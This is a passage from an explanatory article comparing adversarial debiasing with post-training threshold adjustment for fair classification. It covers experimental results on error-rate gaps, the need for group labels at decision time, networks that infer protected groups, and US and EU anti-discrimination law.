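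None of the tested methods was adversarial. They included the clustering method of Zemel and colleagues, which Edwards and Storkey's adversary had outperformed in 2015, and exponentiated gradient. Exponentiated gradient is also a game between two players, but the second player sets the weights on the fairness constraints and does not predict anyone's group. Applying the findings to adversarial debiasing is therefore an extrapolation. It is reasonable for tables of personal records, where Cruz and Hardt think the best models come close to the best possible scores. It is weaker for images and text, which they did not test, and adversaries have their best results on text.

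The counts that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 allow a rough comparison of the two methods. Without the untreated predictor's scores, equalising its error rates after training would require randomly removing the "high earner" label from about 9% of the men who had it and adding it to about 6% of the women who lacked it. Both sexes would then have a true positive rate of 57.8% and a false positive rate of 8.4%, and accuracy would be 83.6%. The predictor trained against their adversary was more accurate, at 84.5%, but left a gap of 1.6 points between the sexes (the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates).

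But anyone with the scores could lower the women's cut-off instead of picking women at random. If women then matched the men's original error rates, accuracy would be the 84.3% calculated earlier, with no gap. This calculation slightly favours the adjustment, because it sets and measures the error rates on the same people. On this dataset, the two approaches perform about equally well.

### When adjustment helps and when it harms

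Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's threshold tool to 21 pairs of a model and a dataset, including criminal justice, lending, health and education data. With equalised odds as the target, the gap fell in 15 pairs and rose in six. Of the 14 pairs that started with a gap above 0.1, only four ended below it, all on the same law school data. Four of the six increases were among the seven pairs that started below 0.1, including a rise from 0.073 to 0.177 in one model of agricultural loans.

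Two features of the experiment explain many of these poor results for a method that is supposed to equalise error rates exactly. The first is that some groups were tiny: the test data on criminal defendants included only one Native American and seven Asian defendants. The gap is the difference between the best and worst treated groups. One model's equalised odds gap on those data was 1.000 before any adjustment and 0.296 with the tiny groups left out.

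Second, Narla chose the cut-offs on the records used to train the models. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) can fit its training records almost perfectly, so its error rates on those records are a poor guide to its error rates on new people. On a dataset of 395 pupils, aiming for demographic parity this way raised a random forest's parity gap from 0.235 to 0.363. With cut-offs chosen on held-out records, the gap fell to 0.007. Figures from so few pupils are noisy, but choosing cut-offs on held-out records also reversed the harm to a random forest on the health data. For the simpler models, it gave smaller improvements than choosing them on the training records.

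Training for fairness has the same weakness, and it is harder to fix. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, trained a decision tree on the Adult data with one of Fairlearn's training-time methods. The difference in true positive rates between groups was zero on the training data and 8.8 points on the test data. Their own tool, which sets group cut-offs on held-out data, left a difference of 1.1 points at the same accuracy. The cut-offs are a few numbers, so fitting them takes far less data than training a second network on people the predictor has not seen. Even so, a lender with 20 repayers in group B would struggle to set that group's cut-off accurately.

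*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared eight fairness methods on models trained with synthetic data. The synthetic records were generated from deliberately noisy statistics, which limits what the records can reveal about any real person. Over 20 runs for each setting, methods that adjusted finished predictions tended to give the most stable balance of fairness and accuracy. The two training-time methods stayed close to the untreated model's accuracy but reduced unfairness less. None of the methods used an adversary, and the study's error-rate measure covered only true positive rates.

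Combining the two approaches seems to add little. In experiments on equalised odds, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained a model for fairness up to a set level and then adjusted its outputs. The combination generally performed between the two methods used alone.

### Who needs the group label, and when

The main defence of adversarial training is practical, because the adversary needs group labels only during training, whereas group cut-offs require the lender to know every applicant's group when making a decision. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) describes this requirement as a serious obstacle to using methods like Hardt and colleagues'. Arévalo and Oliva's comparison of fairness methods in *CAFP* (2026) likewise lists equalised odds adjustment as using the protected attribute at decision time,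 and adversarial representation learning as not using it.

The defence holds only if the predictor doesn't receive group membership as an input. The predictors in the 2018 synthetic and income tests both received it, though Beutel and colleagues' version works without it.

Threshold adjustment can also work without knowing a person's true group at prediction time. Delaney and colleagues train a second classifier to guess each person's group, then set a cut-off for each guessed group so that error rates match across the true groups. The adjustment is weaker where the guesses are poor. Arévalo and Oliva instead run the finished model once for each possible value of the group label and average the two predictions. In nine experiments, this reduced AIF360's average measure of error-rate differences by up to 45%. However, it removes only the label's direct effect, so proxies such as occupation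 still influence the predictions.

A result in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) further weakens the defence. The paper derives the most accurate predictor that can meet a fairness limit without seeing the group. This predictor compares each person's chance of a positive outcome with a cut-off that depends on how likely that person is to belong to each combination of group and outcome. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying can therefore face different cut-offs, because one has a record typical of group A and the other a record typical of group B. An adversarially trained predictor that was as accurate as possible under the same limit would have to make equivalent decisions, so it would still treat people according to an estimate of their group, even though it would not need the group label.

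The case for adversarial training is stronger when people don't fall into separate groups or the output isn't a yes-or-no decision. Nobody can set a cut-off for every possible age, and dividing people into age bands ignores differences within each band. An insurance premium has no cut-off to adjust. An adversary can handle both cases, subject to the earlier caveat about squared-error loss. Successful adversarial training also produces a score with equal error rates across groups at every cut-off, whereas Hardt and colleagues' procedure equalises them only at the chosen cut-off. A lender using that procedure would have to repeat it if it later tightened its lending.

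Both approaches are harder with many groups. Delaney and colleagues' search for cut-offs took 0.04 seconds with two groups and 43 seconds with five, because each added group multiplies the number of combinations. An adversary avoids that search, but it still needs enough people from each group with each outcome to learn from.

### Networks that infer the group

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested whether networks trained for fairness treat people differently according to a group the networks infer. They used photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with attributes such as "smiling", "young" and "male". They formed 72 pairs from nine attributes, using one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the protected group. For each pair, they trained networks with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average predictions,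 set at 12 different strengths. They then trained a linear probe to recover the group from each network's last layer.

In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to go with a more accurate probe, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. If the penalty worked by hiding the group, strengthening it should have made the probe less accurate. When the task was to predict the label "attractive", the probe's accuracy for gender rose by more than eight points, to 98%.

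Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that used the group openly. It had one output for the task, f, and another that estimated the group, g, and it made decisions from the weighted sum

f + a₁g + a₂.

This amounts to a different cut-off for each inferred group. With suitable weights a₁ and a₂, it matched the penalised network's decisions about as closely as a retrained copy of that network did.

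To estimate how many people the penalised network treated differently because of their gender, they kept each person's f and replaced g with the typical value for the other gender. This swap changed up to 30% of the decisions, while only retraining the network from a different random start changed about 7%. In networks trained on altered labels instead of with a penalty, the swap changed up to 35%. It changed few decisions in the "smiling" task, where the penalty had only modestly reduced the gap in positive predictions.

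These experiments concerned demographic parity and did not test an adversary. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect the same result from methods that remove the group from the representation, since the last layer would then have no group information to use. That exception may be narrower in practice, because Parikh and colleagues could still recover patients' sex very well from adversarially trained networks. It also doesn't apply to an output adversary, which does not take the representation as input and so does not push the network to remove the group from it. A network trained against an output adversary could infer each person's group and shift the score to compensate, and the training objective would favour this. Whether such networks do this when the target is equalised odds is still an open experimental question.

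### What the law says

US law restricts the use of group cut-offs. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lohaus and colleagues note that this applies even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, among other grounds, in any part of a credit transaction. Neither statute specifically mentions using these attributes to train a model.

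EU law separates the two uses more clearly. The General Data Protection Regulation puts race and health, but not sex or age, in a specially protected category. Article 22 bars significant decisions made entirely by computer from relying on data in this category, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Other EU directives prohibit sex discrimination in employment and in access to goods and services.

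Lohaus and colleagues' review shows that legal scholars disagree about whether using the group label only in training avoids the US ban on unequal treatment. Kroll and colleagues consider building fairness into the training safer than changing scores afterwards. Bent argues that training with racial data and a fairness constraint already shows an intention to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues think the answer depends on how the particular system behaves, because courts can infer unequal treatment from a pattern of decisions. A network that acts as though it had group cut-offs could therefore be unlawful even if it never received the label. Lohaus and colleagues see one narrow defence, for cases where the recorded outcomes are biased. An employer could then argue that two applicants with the same original score were not in the same position, because the score had underrated one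 of them.
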